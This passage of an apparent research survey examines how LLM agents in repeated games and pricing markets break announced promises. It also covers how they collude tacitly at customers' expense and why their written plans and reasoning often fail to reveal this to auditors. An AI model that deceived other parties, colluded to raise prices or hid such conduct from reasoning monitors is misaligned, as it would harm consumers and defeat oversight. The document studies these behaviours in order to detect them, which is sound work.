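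In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude became honest at similar rates, but only Claude became more cooperative, so the trend in honesty is hard to interpret by itself. GPT-5.2 broke 97 percent of its announcements in the first round and 5 percent in the last, while Claude went from 100 to 8 percent. In the last round, GPT-5.2 earned 5.03 per agent, which means that it contributed almost nothing. Claude earned 6.07, which corresponds to an average contribution of a little over 2 of its 5 tokens.

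Shi and colleagues describe a similar change in groups that combined Claude and GPT-5.2. All the agents ordered the expensive meal, though most announced the cheap one at first. According to the paper, both models were announcing their orders truthfully by about the fourth round, and their trust scores rose to around 4.

The detailed figures support this account for one GPT-5.2 agent among four Claudes. Announcing first, the GPT-5.2 agent broke 21 percent of its announcements over the ten rounds, and the Claudes broke 10 percent of theirs. The figures do not support the account for one Claude among four GPT-5.2 agents, where the rates were 44 and 66 percent. If all the agents had become truthful by the fourth round, they could have broken announcements only in the first three rounds, so neither rate could have been above 30 percent.

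GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements in groups of its own copies, but only 21 percent when it was the only GPT-5.2 in a group of Claudes and spoke first. Anyone using a model's past honesty to judge a new announcement therefore needs to know which other models were in the group at the time.

### When models read announcements differently

In mixed groups, payoffs differed widely between models. A single Llama that announced first earned 0.82 per round in the Diner's Dilemma when the other four agents were GPT-5.2, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claudes, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Llama earned less when it announced last, with 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claudes. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

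Shi and colleagues attribute these gaps to differences in how the models interpret announcements. On their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and cooperates when others say they will, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk and defect whatever Llama announces. This would explain why Llama did worse when it spoke last, since hearing more announcements would only mislead it more.

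All the diners pay the same share of the bill, so their payoffs differ only by how much they enjoy their meals. The gap of 1.55 means that Llama ordered the cheap meal about 31 percentage points more often than the GPT-5.2 agents, and the gap of 2.60 means it did so about 52 points more often than the Claudes. The payoffs don't show whether Llama cooperated because it believed the others or simply cooperates more.

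Shi and colleagues measured how agents responded to each other by counting how often one agent's action matched another's announcement. When Llama spoke first among GPT-5.2 agents, its orders matched their announcements 52 percent of the time, and their orders matched its announcements 43 percent of the time. This fits the explanation only weakly. Among Claudes, the difference was reversed, with 55 percent for Llama and 80 percent for the Claudes, although Llama did worse there. A match is also weak evidence of influence, because two agents can match by chance or because one usually orders the same thing.

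Llama's behavior among copies of itself also conflicts with the explanation that Llama trusts announcements and GPT-5.2 exploits that trust. Those Llama agents saw everyone else announce EXPENSIVE and ordered CHEAP anyway, so they were not following announcements literally. And when two Llamas played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llamas earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents. The payoffs imply that the GPT-5.2 agents in these groups ordered the cheap meal about 90 percent of the time. The explanation cannot account for this reversal. Changing the announcements that each model reads would be a better test.

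In El Farol, a listener did well despite false announcements. Llama agents almost always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home. When a single Claude spoke last among four Llamas, it earned 8.55 per round out of a possible 10, so it must have gone to the bar in most rounds. If it had believed the four announcements, it would have expected an overcrowded bar and stayed home. It could have learned to expect the opposite of what the Llamas announced, or relied on their past actions.

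The Llamas earned 0.04 in those groups and 0.01 among themselves, so Claude's success did not come at their expense. The paper's text describes the payoff gaps in El Farol as minimal, but its table gives a gap of 8.51 here, which is large but does not establish exploitation.

### Assigned promises and voluntary apologies

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a companion study by some of the same researchers, assigned the promises instead of letting the agents write them. Nine models played single rounds of the same six games, in groups of three, four or five. The researchers tested one model at a time, showed it every possible combination of announcements, and took the most common of five answers as its decision. On average, the models broke 56.6 percent of their assigned promises, and group size made little difference.

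That figure is lower than the average of about two thirds expected over the six games from a model that ignored its assigned promises. Such a model would break about half of them in the games with two choices and about five sixths in those with six. The models thus seem to have given their promises some weight, although a promise can also match what a model would have done anyway. In the games with two choices, they took more than 70 percent of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise.

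The researchers also had GPT-5.1 score the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases of promise-breaking. The scale runs from no mention of the announcement, through neutral phrases such as "reconsidering", to explicit talk of lying or of what the others can observe. When they broke a promise, most of the models usually didn't acknowledge it in their reasoning. An overseer who searched the reasoning for words such as "deceive" would therefore miss much of the promise-breaking. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found premeditated deviations, which may be because their task required agents to write down an intended action and a planned announcement separately.

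In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied apologies, which do not state an intended action but would lead many readers to expect cooperation. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended. Each copy decided whether to apologize, wrote a message of up to 30 words and chose a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. After seeing each other's answers, both chose whether to cooperate in one more round. The study tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3.

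Conciliatory messages did not reliably precede cooperation. Mistral apologized after the other player had exploited it, but kept defecting even when the other player cooperated. Claude apologized even after both players had cooperated. If a model apologizes in nearly every situation, its apologies are of little use for predicting what it will do next.

In a second experiment, an agent could compensate the other player when it apologized by taking on some of that player's penalty. After one player alone had defected, apologies with compensation were followed by mutual cooperation between GPT-5.5 or Gemini agents, but not between Claude or Mistral agents, so compensation did not make an apology a reliable signal across models. Sincere and insincere agents give up the same amount when they compensate, whereas only a dishonest seller could lose the deposit in Lei and colleagues' marketplace.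 Both players were copies of one model, so their cooperation may reflect a shared tendency more than a response to the apology.

### Written plans in a pricing market

These games have only a few possible actions, and their rules state the payoffs. The pricing agents of Fish and colleagues have a harder problem because they must learn from experience how customers respond to prices. They cannot send messages, but each agent keeps one file for plans and another for insights. The agent rewrites both files every round and sees them in its next prompt, so a plan written in one round can influence the price it sets in the next.

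In the main experiment, pairs of GPT-4 agents played 42 runs of 300 rounds each. Half the runs used a prompt that repeated the importance of profit and warned against undermining it. The other half used a prompt that encouraged risky exploration and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the Nash level with both prompts but substantially higher with the first.

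Fish and colleagues looked for a reason in the plans, which they split into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war. To separate sentences about avoiding a price war from those about starting one, the researchers converted each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning and compared it with reference sentences such as "Avoid a price war" and "Start a price war". By this measure, 221 of the 239 were about avoiding price wars. About 60 percent of those 221 came from the profit-focused prompt, although it produced slightly less than half of all the sentences.

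A broader analysis grouped all the sentences into 20 topics. Plans from the profit-focused prompt were more often about maintaining prices and reacting to the competitor, while plans from the other prompt were more often about undercutting and exploring.

These differences could arise even if the plans didn't influence prices, because the prompt could affect both. The researchers therefore tested the plans directly. They took three sentences about avoiding price wars, such as one advising against drastic price drops. For each agent in each run, they went back to the start of each round from 2 to 13, replaced the agent's plan with one of these sentences and emptied its insights file. The agent then set a new price, which they compared with its original price for that round. They repeated the test with four sentences that recommended undercutting.

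| Implanted plan | Prices compared | All runs | Profit-focused prompt | Exploration prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | 3,024 | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | 4,032 | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Both kinds of plan moved prices in the direction they recommended. Fish and colleagues estimate that each effect is about 5 percent of the difference between cost and the monopoly price. With their Nash price of 1.47 and monopoly price of 1.92, a price increase of 0.039 raises the price-based collusion index by less than 0.1.

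Replacing a whole plan and erasing the insights could change a price even if the new sentence were irrelevant. The researchers did both for each kind of implant, at the same points in the same runs, so the difference of 0.077 between the two kinds is better evidence of the wording's effect than either kind's difference from the original prices. That 0.077 corresponds to about 0.17 on the collusion index. The reported p-values, all below 0.01, are probably too small because the tests treat thousands of prices from 42 runs as independent.

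The warning about price wars had less effect on agents with the profit-focused prompt than on the others. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, even though their plans seldom mentioned doing so. If this interpretation is right, the written plans leave out part of what keeps prices high.

In a later experiment, Fish and colleagues added an instruction to the exploration prompt that profit received sooner is better than profit received later. The new plans were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars, but the average price in the final rounds was almost the same, at 1.685 compared with 1.689. Prices rose when the researchers implanted this concern, but how often agents expressed it did not predict a price difference between these two prompts, which is another reason to be careful with the text of the plans.

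The implant test shows that the plans file can influence an agent's next price, but it does not show how often agents charged the prices they had planned, a comparison that Shi and colleagues' design allows. It also covers only the opening rounds and the immediate response. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt, and found that prices averaged 1.79, again above the Nash level. They did not repeat the implant test, so the effect of plans on newer models is unknown.

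The test also does not establish that an agent's original plan was the reason for its original price. A model may respond to a plan that someone else put in its file, yet write plans that leave out what drives its own choices. Fish and colleagues cite several papers that warn against taking a model's explanations at face value. They also chose not to ask the agents to describe their strategies, because earlier research had found that models do this unreliably. A plan that played no part in choosing the price could still predict it, but that link could disappear without warning when the model, the prompt or the market changes.

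### What carries over from promise games to markets

Shi and colleagues' agents knew the payoffs, chose between a few actions and saw the past only through their own assessments of the other players, so the study's percentages are not estimates of how often sellers would break a price agreement. A pricing agent may see 100 rounds of exact prices, and that record could predict its actions well enough to make its plans and announcements redundant.

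The method carries over more easily. A researcher could have sellers write a plan, announce a price and then set one, and could then compare the three. The definition of a broken commitment would need some tolerance, so that a seller that announces 1.93 and charges 1.92 isn't counted as breaking its commitment. The games with choices from 0 to 5 already have this problem, because an agent that announces a contribution of 3 and contributes 2 counts the same as one that announces 3 and contributes nothing.

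Pricing also falls between the Diner's Dilemma and the Volunteer's Dilemma. Undercutting a high price is profitable in any single round, like ordering the expensive meal, but the best price depends on what the rival charges, just as the best choice in the Volunteer's Dilemma depends on what others do. A seller's plan should therefore be a better predictor of whether it will undercut than of the exact price it will charge, especially if the seller hears its rival's announcement after writing the plan.

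Both kinds of mismatch in the Diner's Dilemma would mislead an auditor who judged a market by its messages. Sellers that announce the Nash price and charge it always keep their word, but they are competing. Sellers that behaved like the Llama diners would announce price cuts but keep their prices high, so their messages would look like evidence of competition.

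## Talk without collusion, and collusion without talk

LLM agents in markets can plan in writing to collude and then compete (collusion on paper). They can also keep prices high although nothing they write reads as collusive (hidden collusion). To detect either, researchers need a test for collusion that doesn't depend on what the agents wrote. A high price alone doesn't prove collusion, because a seller that misjudges its customers may also charge too much.

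### Forcing a price cut

Tran and Yu force price cuts to test whether a high price is enforced, meaning that the rival's reaction would make cheating unprofitable. In a copy of the market, they change one seller's price for a single round, either cutting it by 10 percent or setting it to the seller's best response, the price that earns the most against the rival's current price.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 in the original, and one of them cuts its price to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then charges 1.81 in the original and 1.63 in the copy, it has matched the full cut, which is a response of 1. A rival that ignores the cut has a response of 0. At these prices, a seller that only maximizes its current profit would lower its price by about 0.43 for each unit of the cut, so only a clearly larger response counts as punishment.

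The test also measures whether a price cut is profitable. With 100 potential customers, each seller earns about 32.8 per round when both charge 1.81, and a seller that undercuts the other earns 36.8 in the round of the cut. If the rival then matches the cut for one round while the first seller returns to 1.81, the first seller earns only 22.9 in that round, so it gains 4 and then loses about 10. If the rival lowers its price by only 0.43 per unit of the cut, the first seller roughly breaks even. These outcomes are hard to tell apart in noisy sessions, so for GPT-5.2, Tran and Yu base their verdict on the size of the rival's response.

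They also ran the test on agents they had told to punish, to check that it detects punishment. They ran it as well on "myopic" agents they had told to consider only the current round's profit, which have no reason to punish. Because the forced cut lasts only one round, the test would miss a seller that tolerates a single cut but punishes repeated ones.

### Writing about price wars

Tran and Yu ran GPT-5.2 in the pricing game for eight sessions of 100 rounds, using the prompt and memory files of Fish and colleagues. They searched the agents' text for "price war" and for words beginning with "retaliat", and found at least one in 46 percent of GPT-5.2's responses. The figure for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was at most 16 percent.

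Of the nine models tested in this game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. When a rival cut its price by 10 percent, GPT-5.2 lowered its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, while a seller maximizing its current profit would have lowered it by 0.37. When told to consider only the current round, GPT-5.2 lowered its price by 0.45 per unit and mentioned price wars or retaliation in 2 percent of responses. Its talk and conduct changed together, but the new instruction could have caused both changes.

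Among the open-weight models, talk of retaliation predicted pricing behavior poorly. Qwen3-8B mentioned price wars or retaliation in about 15 percent of its responses when it reasoned before answering, but it followed price cuts no further than a profit-maximizing seller would. Qwen3-32B mentioned neither, yet it followed best-response cuts by 0.51 per unit, more than such a seller would. Its myopic version followed them by 0.48, so this was probably habit rather than punishment.

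Even GPT-5.2 did not start price wars. One of its plans was to match a price cut in the next round "(do not undercut)", and it did match cuts. Its readiness to do so did not usually lead to a cartel either. The table shows how many of the two sellers' final plans in each session included a rule to answer a price cut with a cut. The price index covers rounds 51 to 100.

| Session | Final plans with such a rule | Price index | Profit as a multiple of Nash profit |
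|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.41 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.23 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.32 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.68 | 1.29 |

Only sessions 4 and 8 settled at cartel-like prices. In session 3, both sellers planned to defend a price of about 2.56, which was so high that they earned less than they would have by competing. The average profit over all eight sessions was 1.14 times the Nash profit, but the difference was not significant. The two sessions in which neither final plan had such a rule were, if anything, slightly more profitable than the rest. With so few sessions, this comparison can't rule out a link, but it doesn't support treating a written threat as a sign of a working cartel.

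The effect of a written plan also depends on the rest of the prompt. Tran and Yu restored session 4 at its end, when both sellers charged about 1.81, and forced six price cuts. The rival matched each one in full. They then restored the same prices, history and memory files but changed the goal sentence so that only the current round's profit counted. Over four cuts, the rival now lowered its price by an average of 0.40 for each 1.00 of the cut, about as much as a profit-maximizing seller would.

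The instruction to match cuts was still in the file. Someone who read only the plan would have made the same forecast both times and been wrong once. The test was small, and the researchers picked the session because of its prices, but it suggests that an auditor should read an agent's plan together with its goal.

### Proposals to act together

Tran and Yu also gave agents a message channel, but in a trading market instead of the pricing game. In each round, two traders privately learn what an asset is worth and decide how much of it to buy or sell. The price moves with the total of all orders, including random ones from uninformed traders, so each trader gets a worse price when the other trades heavily in the same direction. At the Nash outcome, each orders 0.71 units per unit of value. The two would collude by trading less. They would earn the most together if each ordered 0.53 units,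 which would raise their profit by an eighth.

With each order, a trader could send a message of up to 30 words, which the other trader saw in the next round. Every condition had 40 sessions of 200 rounds, and an LLM judge classified 300 messages per condition. The percentages in the table exclude messages stating that the asset's value was zero, since trading little is then the best choice anyway. Profits are multiples of the Nash profit, so a negative figure is a loss.

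| Traders | Profit without messages | Profit with messages | Proposed acting together | Proposed trading more | Proposed trading less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, seeing each other's orders | −0.1 | −15.1 | 84% | 54% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B, seeing only total orders | 0.3 | −5.6 | 79% | 55% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B, seeing each other's orders | −22.3 | −98.0 | 16% | 18% | 16% |

The Qwen traders proposed acting together in about four in five messages, yet they traded further from the cartel outcome and lost much more money than traders without messages. The 95 percent intervals for profit with and without messages do not overlap in any row, though the intervals for the Qwen traders with messages are wide.

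The content of the messages explains why they did not produce a cartel. More than half of Qwen's messages proposed trading more, whereas a cartel would trade less. One trader suggested that both "sell in sync to minimize price impact", but selling at the same time increases the impact. The timing was also wrong. A proposal to buy together because the value was high reached the other trader one round later, after the software had drawn a new value.

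Such a message could still predict what its sender did. A trader that wrote "V is positive. Let's buy" probably bought, but it would probably have bought anyway, because a positive value is a reason to buy. Anyone who already knew the value would have learned little from the message.

Bad proposals cannot fully explain the losses, though. Mistral's traders seldom proposed acting together, yet their losses more than quadrupled. Perhaps having to write messages, or having an extra line in the prompt, made these small models trade worse. The experiment did not include a condition with unrelated messages, which could have tested this.

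The traders proposed cooperation, but none of their messages threatened to punish a trader for trading more than agreed. Two traders each sent a message every round, so the four runs (including a repeat of Mistral's) could have produced up to 64,000 messages. None contained "punish", "retaliat", "defect", "cheat" or "betray". When the researchers forced one trader to deviate, the other showed no measurable response. In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, human sellers also soon stopped colluding when their promises came without a harsh enough threat.

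Keyword counts can make such talk look more collusive than it is. Tran and Yu compared the judge's labels with a search for words such as "together", "coordinate" and "let's", and the two agreed on 74 percent of messages. The search counted every "let's", even in messages such as "V is zero. Let's stay neutral". The judge found coordination in 71 percent of the messages in the first Qwen condition. If every disagreement there was a false positive from the search, a keyword count would have found it in 97 percent.

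The word "punish" has the same problem. It appeared 48 times in about 382,700 texts of private notes and reasoning from traders whom the researchers had not told to punish, and each time it referred to the market moving against the trader, not to a rival.

### Two sellers, two products and no channel

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied a market in which agents could not communicate but divided the customers between them anyway. Two firms each made two products, A and B, and chose how many units of each to sell. The price of a product fell as the firms sold more of it:

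price = 100 − (total units sold) / 2

In the main runs, one firm could make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. Each run lasted 50 rounds, though the firms were not told this. Each firm's prompt contained its results from the last 15 rounds, including its market shares, and the plans and insights it had written for itself.

To measure how far the firms had divided the market, Lin and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure concentration. It is the sum of the squared market shares:

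HHI = s₁² + s₂²

If the two firms split a product equally, its HHI is 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5, the lowest value possible with two sellers. A 70–30 split gives 0.58, and a product that only one firm sells has an HHI of 1.

At the Nash outcome, each firm sells about 47 units of the product it makes at lower cost and 27 of the other, so the HHI for each product is 0.54. Both products sell at 63.33, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm instead sells only its lower-cost product, its profit is highest when it sells 60 units at a price of 70, which earns it 1,800 per round.

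In a run that Lin and colleagues present as representative, two copies of GPT-4.1 reached an HHI of 1 for both products. Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73 percent of its Nash level. Complete division at the most profitable prices would have lowered it to about 67 percent, so the firms captured most of the possible gain at their customers' expense. Several other models from 2025 or earlier also divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt customers.

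The HHI cannot distinguish collusion from efficiency, because a firm that is much better at making a product may become its only seller without any understanding between the firms. The modest cost difference here, however, would not lead to complete division of the market at the Nash outcome. Lin and colleagues also report a run with costs of 49 and 50 in which the agents still divided the market. The Nash HHI in that run is barely above 0.5, so efficiency cannot explain the division.

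The prompt is harder to rule out as a cause. It included the advice that producing very little or none of a product "may be justified" if this brought more profit, especially when costs were high. One GPT-4.1 firm wrote that leaving the market for B was advisable when total supply kept the price below cost. A firm that follows this advice after a few bad rounds may leave the other firm with a monopoly, even though neither has tried to divide the market.

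Whether the firms colluded therefore depends on why they stayed out. If one firm sells 60 units of A at 70, the other can enter with 20 units, push the price down to 60 and earn an extra 200 in that round. If its entry returned both firms to the Nash outcome for good, it would earn about 356 less in every later round than if it had stayed out. Staying out would therefore be more profitable if the firm valued next round's profit at 36 percent or more of this round's.

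Because the firms did not return to a market they had left, Lin and colleagues infer that the firms understood this threat. One firm's notes do mention the risk of retaliation, but a Claude 3.7 Sonnet firm wrote that it could profitably re-enter a market it had given up. A firm that has stopped experimenting would also stay out, even if it feared nothing. A forced-deviation test would help, in which the researchers make one firm sell 20 units of the other's product for a round and see how the other responds.

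Judged by outcome, the GPT-4.1 run is executed collusion, because the firms earned more at their customers' expense. No one has shown that it meets Tran and Yu's stricter standard of enforcement. An auditor who searched for messages would have found none, and many of the private notes describe an ordinary search for profitable quantities.

### A warning about the regulator

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeats the pricing experiment of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tests three ways to lower prices. The agents could not message each other. In the first condition, the prompt included a warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalize sustained high prices. In the second, the software secretly deducted a penalty that grew with how far and how long prices had stayed above the Nash level, and the agents saw only the remaining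 profit. In the third, a simple program joined the market and charged random prices close to 1.47.

The study reports 1,610 sentences about price wars in the agents' plans without an intervention and 503 with the warning, and concludes that the warning made price wars less prominent in their reasoning. But the two counts probably cover different numbers of runs. The figure of 1,610 first appears in the analysis of the full replication, which had 42 runs, and the warning condition had only 14. That would make the drop very small, from about 38 sentences per run without the warning to 36 with it.

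The table shows the counts per run under this assumption and the average prices over the last 50 rounds. The prices without an intervention come from the 14 runs that used the same currency scale as the other conditions. The Nash price is 1.47, or about 1.39 with the third seller.

| Condition | Profit-focused prompt: price-war sentences per run | Profit-focused prompt: price | Exploration prompt: price-war sentences per run | Exploration prompt: price |
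|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41 | 1.73 | 36 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 30 | 1.58 | 42 | 1.45 |
| Hidden penalty | 59 | 1.51 | 37 | 1.43 |
| Third seller | 11 | 1.33 | 12 | 1.29 |

If the 1,610 sentences came from only 14 runs, the two figures in the first row would be three times as high, and every intervention would have reduced talk of price wars. The study does not state which runs the sentences came from.

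With the warning, average prices stayed above the Nash level only for agents with the profit-focused prompt, and six of their seven runs ended above it. Agents with the exploration prompt charged slightly less than the Nash price with or without the warning. The significance tests compare the two prompts, not the warned agents with the unwarned ones, so even the drop from 1.73 to 1.58 could be partly due to chance.

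The hidden penalty better illustrates how little the text reveals. It brought the profit-focused agents' prices close to the Nash level, but their plans mentioned price wars more often than before, by the per-run count. A search of the plans for "penalty", "fine" and "regulat" found no clear sign that the agents had noticed the regulator. Most matches referred to losing sales to a cheaper rival or to market "self-regulation", or were parts of words such as "refine".

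*Faithful yet Collusive* found, across nine models, that an agent's written reasoning can match how it sets prices without revealing that it is colluding.

### Why the words and the conduct differ

Agents that talk about colluding but do not achieve it may be trying to collude and carrying it out badly. Tran and Yu's controls suggest that this depends on the market. When they told Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and respond to any price cut with one round at the Nash price, it did so, earned 1.51 times the Nash profit and made cheating unprofitable. Without these instructions, it had priced far above the monopoly level and earned less than the Nash profit. In the pricing game, then, it could follow a collusive strategy but did not find one by itself.

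In the trading market, the same model complied only partly when told to order the cartel's quantity, while the larger Qwen3-32B complied. Poor execution may therefore explain some of the losses among traders who sent messages, but most of those traders had not proposed a sensible cartel.

The lack of credible punishment has more support. Tran and Yu had untrained models play against a scripted rival that undercut the monopoly price in about half the rounds. A costly price war would deter the rival for ten rounds. Four Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters responded with a price war twice in 31,543 opportunities, and two small Llama models did so in 1.5 percent of theirs. Agents that almost never try such a punishment cannot deter this kind of cheating, whatever they promise each other. GPT-5.2 did not take this test, but it does match price cuts, which shows that not every model has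 this weakness.

Agents can also use cooperative wording out of habit. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, agents under the hidden penalty sometimes planned to maintain "stable coordination" around 1.47, the Nash price. An LLM judge might well score such a plan as collusive, although the price is fully competitive. The price alone would predict what customers pay better than the price combined with the word "coordination".

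High prices can arise without coordination. Tran and Yu checked for this by multiplying every price and cost by ten. This changes only the currency unit, so a real equilibrium, collusive or not, keeps the same price index. The index for Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 0.85 to −0.09. Its sellers had seemed to be charging nearly the monopoly price on the original scale, but they had apparently just settled on numbers that looked reasonable. The index changed for six of the seven open-weight setups Tran and Yu tested this way.

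The same explanation fits DeepSeek-V3.1 less well. Its prices, adjusted for scale, did not differ significantly across three currency units, though each group had only a few runs. Its prices also followed the rival's previous price, a pattern Fish and colleagues read as consistent with reward and punishment. But Tran and Yu found a stronger link in a myopic agent that had no reason to punish, so the pattern does not establish that the agents were enforcing the high price. Determining whether they were would require a forced price cut, which the replication did not include.

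Agents also copy numbers from their prompts. Tran and Yu trained 19 versions of a small Qwen model on the pricing game, then added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the models' prompts. In the first round, 16 of them charged exactly 1.34 at least 97 percent of the time, although none had done so without the line. A rival's message that names a price also puts a number in the prompt, so a listener might charge that price without having agreed to anything. To find out whether a proposal persuades the listener, researchers should therefore also test a neutral line that contains the same number.

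## Conditions that make communication informative

Agents that talk about colluding often fail to collude, so whether a message is informative depends on conditions such as the speaker's incentives, what the other agents can see and remember, and how the conversation proceeds. Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from prices, and only a few studies compare what an agent announced with what it then did.

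### The gain from cheating and the length of play

A promise should be more reliable when an agent would gain little now and lose a lot later by breaking it, as the discount-factor condition implies. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* measures the immediate gain as the best payoff an agent could get if everyone else kept their word, minus the payoff it would get by keeping its own. In the pricing game, a seller gains 7.6 (41.3 − 33.7) by breaking a joint promise to charge the monopoly price of 1.93, but nothing by breaking one to charge the Nash price of 1.47.

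This condition has some of the best evidence on prediction, because that study and the games of Shi and colleagues both compare promises with actions. Models often broke promises when they stood to gain, but some also broke them without any motive to lie.

When Lorè and colleagues let small models exchange messages, cooperation rose slightly more in the prisoner's dilemma, where players have an incentive to break a promise to cooperate, than in the stag hunt, where such a promise can be credible. The share of rounds in which both models cooperated rose from 42 to 72 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 56 to 83 percent in the stag hunt.

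The effect of game length remains largely untested. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Lorè and colleagues told the agents when the game would end, so their results cannot show whether announcements become less reliable as a known last round approaches.

### Equal patience and information

Two sellers can keep prices high only if both care enough about future profit. If one does not, the other has little reason to believe its promise. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tests how this affects prices by writing a discount factor into each seller's prompt, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. The main experiments use a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, with ten runs per condition. A smaller check uses OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition.

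| Sellers | Average price, DeepSeek | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both patient, but one cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |

The DeepSeek results fit the theory well. The paper interprets the GPT-5-mini results the same way, because prices were again lower when the sellers differed. But the equally patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged far more than the monopoly price of about 1.93. If both had charged the average price, each would have earned about 24 per round, hardly more than the Nash profit of 22. By the same calculation, the sellers that differed in patience would have earned about 33 and those that differed in information about 32, so the differences may have helped the GPT-5-mini sellers.

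Information matters because a seller can get away with a price cut that its rival does not notice. If the rival notices a cut with probability ρ, the discount-factor condition becomes

δ ≥ (D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)]

where C, D and N are again the profits from colluding, undercutting and charging the Nash price. In the pricing game, the threshold is 0.40 if the rival always notices, 0.57 if it notices half the time and 0.87 if it notices one cut in ten. By this formula, a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 would keep the high price unless its rival noticed fewer than about 4 percent of cuts.

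In the run that the paper describes in detail, the problem seems simpler. The two sellers never reached a high price that either could defend. The seller without price data chose 1.60 in round 2, saying that it had too little information to change its price, and stayed there. Its rival tried 1.65, got no response and settled at 1.55. A message proposing a high price might have helped, so unequal information could make communication more useful even though it also makes promises harder to enforce.

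However, the paper's agents send no messages, so its results show when a promise could be worth keeping but not whether an agent would keep it.

### The number of sellers

In theory, each additional seller makes a collusive promise harder to keep. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, three patient DeepSeek sellers charged 2.00 on average, four charged 1.63, and five never met the paper's test for stable prices.

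The paper compares all these prices with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, and reports that five sellers ended only 3 percent above the competitive level. But the Nash price falls as sellers enter, so this comparison understates how far above the competitive level the five sellers ended. The table shows benchmarks recalculated from the paper's demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Collusion index |
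|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

By this measure, five sellers still priced 15 percent above the competitive level. That figure understates the markup, because 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the final round. The five sellers failed to "converge" only in the sense that they did not all stay within 5 percent of one another for 100 rounds, which is harder for five sellers than for two. Competition increased beyond three sellers but did not eliminate high prices.

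*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* compares promises with actions in groups of three to five agents and finds that the share of broken promises changes by only about one percentage point across group sizes. The games lasted a single round, so the agents had no future profits to share. The study therefore tests whether group size alone makes models less honest, not whether a larger cartel makes cheating more tempting. Among human sellers, talking raised profits most in medium-sized groups.

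### Repeated messages and steadier behavior

Human sellers kept prices up only when they could talk before every round. Regular talk lets sellers renew an agreement and repair it after someone cheats. Lorè and colleagues similarly let LLM agents exchange one-sentence messages before each of ten rounds, and measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next.

The experiment used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Harmony and Snowdrift. In Snowdrift, defecting is the better choice if the other agent cooperates and the worse choice if it defects. Each game appeared in six settings, including a neutral one, a market and a friendship. For each combination of model, game and setting, 100 pairs of agents played with messages and 100 without, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

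On average, agents changed their action in 63.8 percent of rounds without messages and 18.9 percent with them. The drop was statistically significant in 71 of the 96 combinations. In five others, all involving friends or teammates, messages made agents change their action significantly more often.

Two models account for most of the average drop. The table also shows the accuracy of a simple forecast that predicts a change of action if the model usually changes, and a repeat otherwise.

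| Model | Changed action, no messages | Changed action, messages | Forecast right, no messages | Forecast right, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 94% | 89% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 92% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 68% | 83% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 63% | 71% |

Without messages, Qwen and Granite alternated almost strictly between the two actions, so their next action was very easy to predict from their last. Messages made these two models steadier but slightly harder to predict. Only Gemma and Falcon became both steadier and more predictable.

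In their replays of past rounds with altered messages, Lorè and colleagues calculated the chance that an agent's actions in two neighboring rounds would differ:

p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing action A in the two rounds. If both are 0.9, the chance is 18 percent. The next table shows how many percentage points each text took off this chance, compared with no text. A negative number means that the agent became less steady.

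| Text before the action | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text, labeled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
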